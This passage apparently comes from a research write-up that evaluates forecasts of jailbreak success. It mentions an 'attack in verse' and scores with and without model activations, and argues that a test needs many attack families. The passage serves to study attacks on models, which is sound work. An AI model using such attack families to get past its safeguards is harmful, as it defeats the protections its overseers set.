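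The scores also depend on luck. If the attack in verse had failed, the original forecasts would have scored 0.22 with activations and 0.21 without. A convincing test would therefore need many attack families, not just thousands of requests from a few, because requests altered in the same way tend to succeed or fail together.
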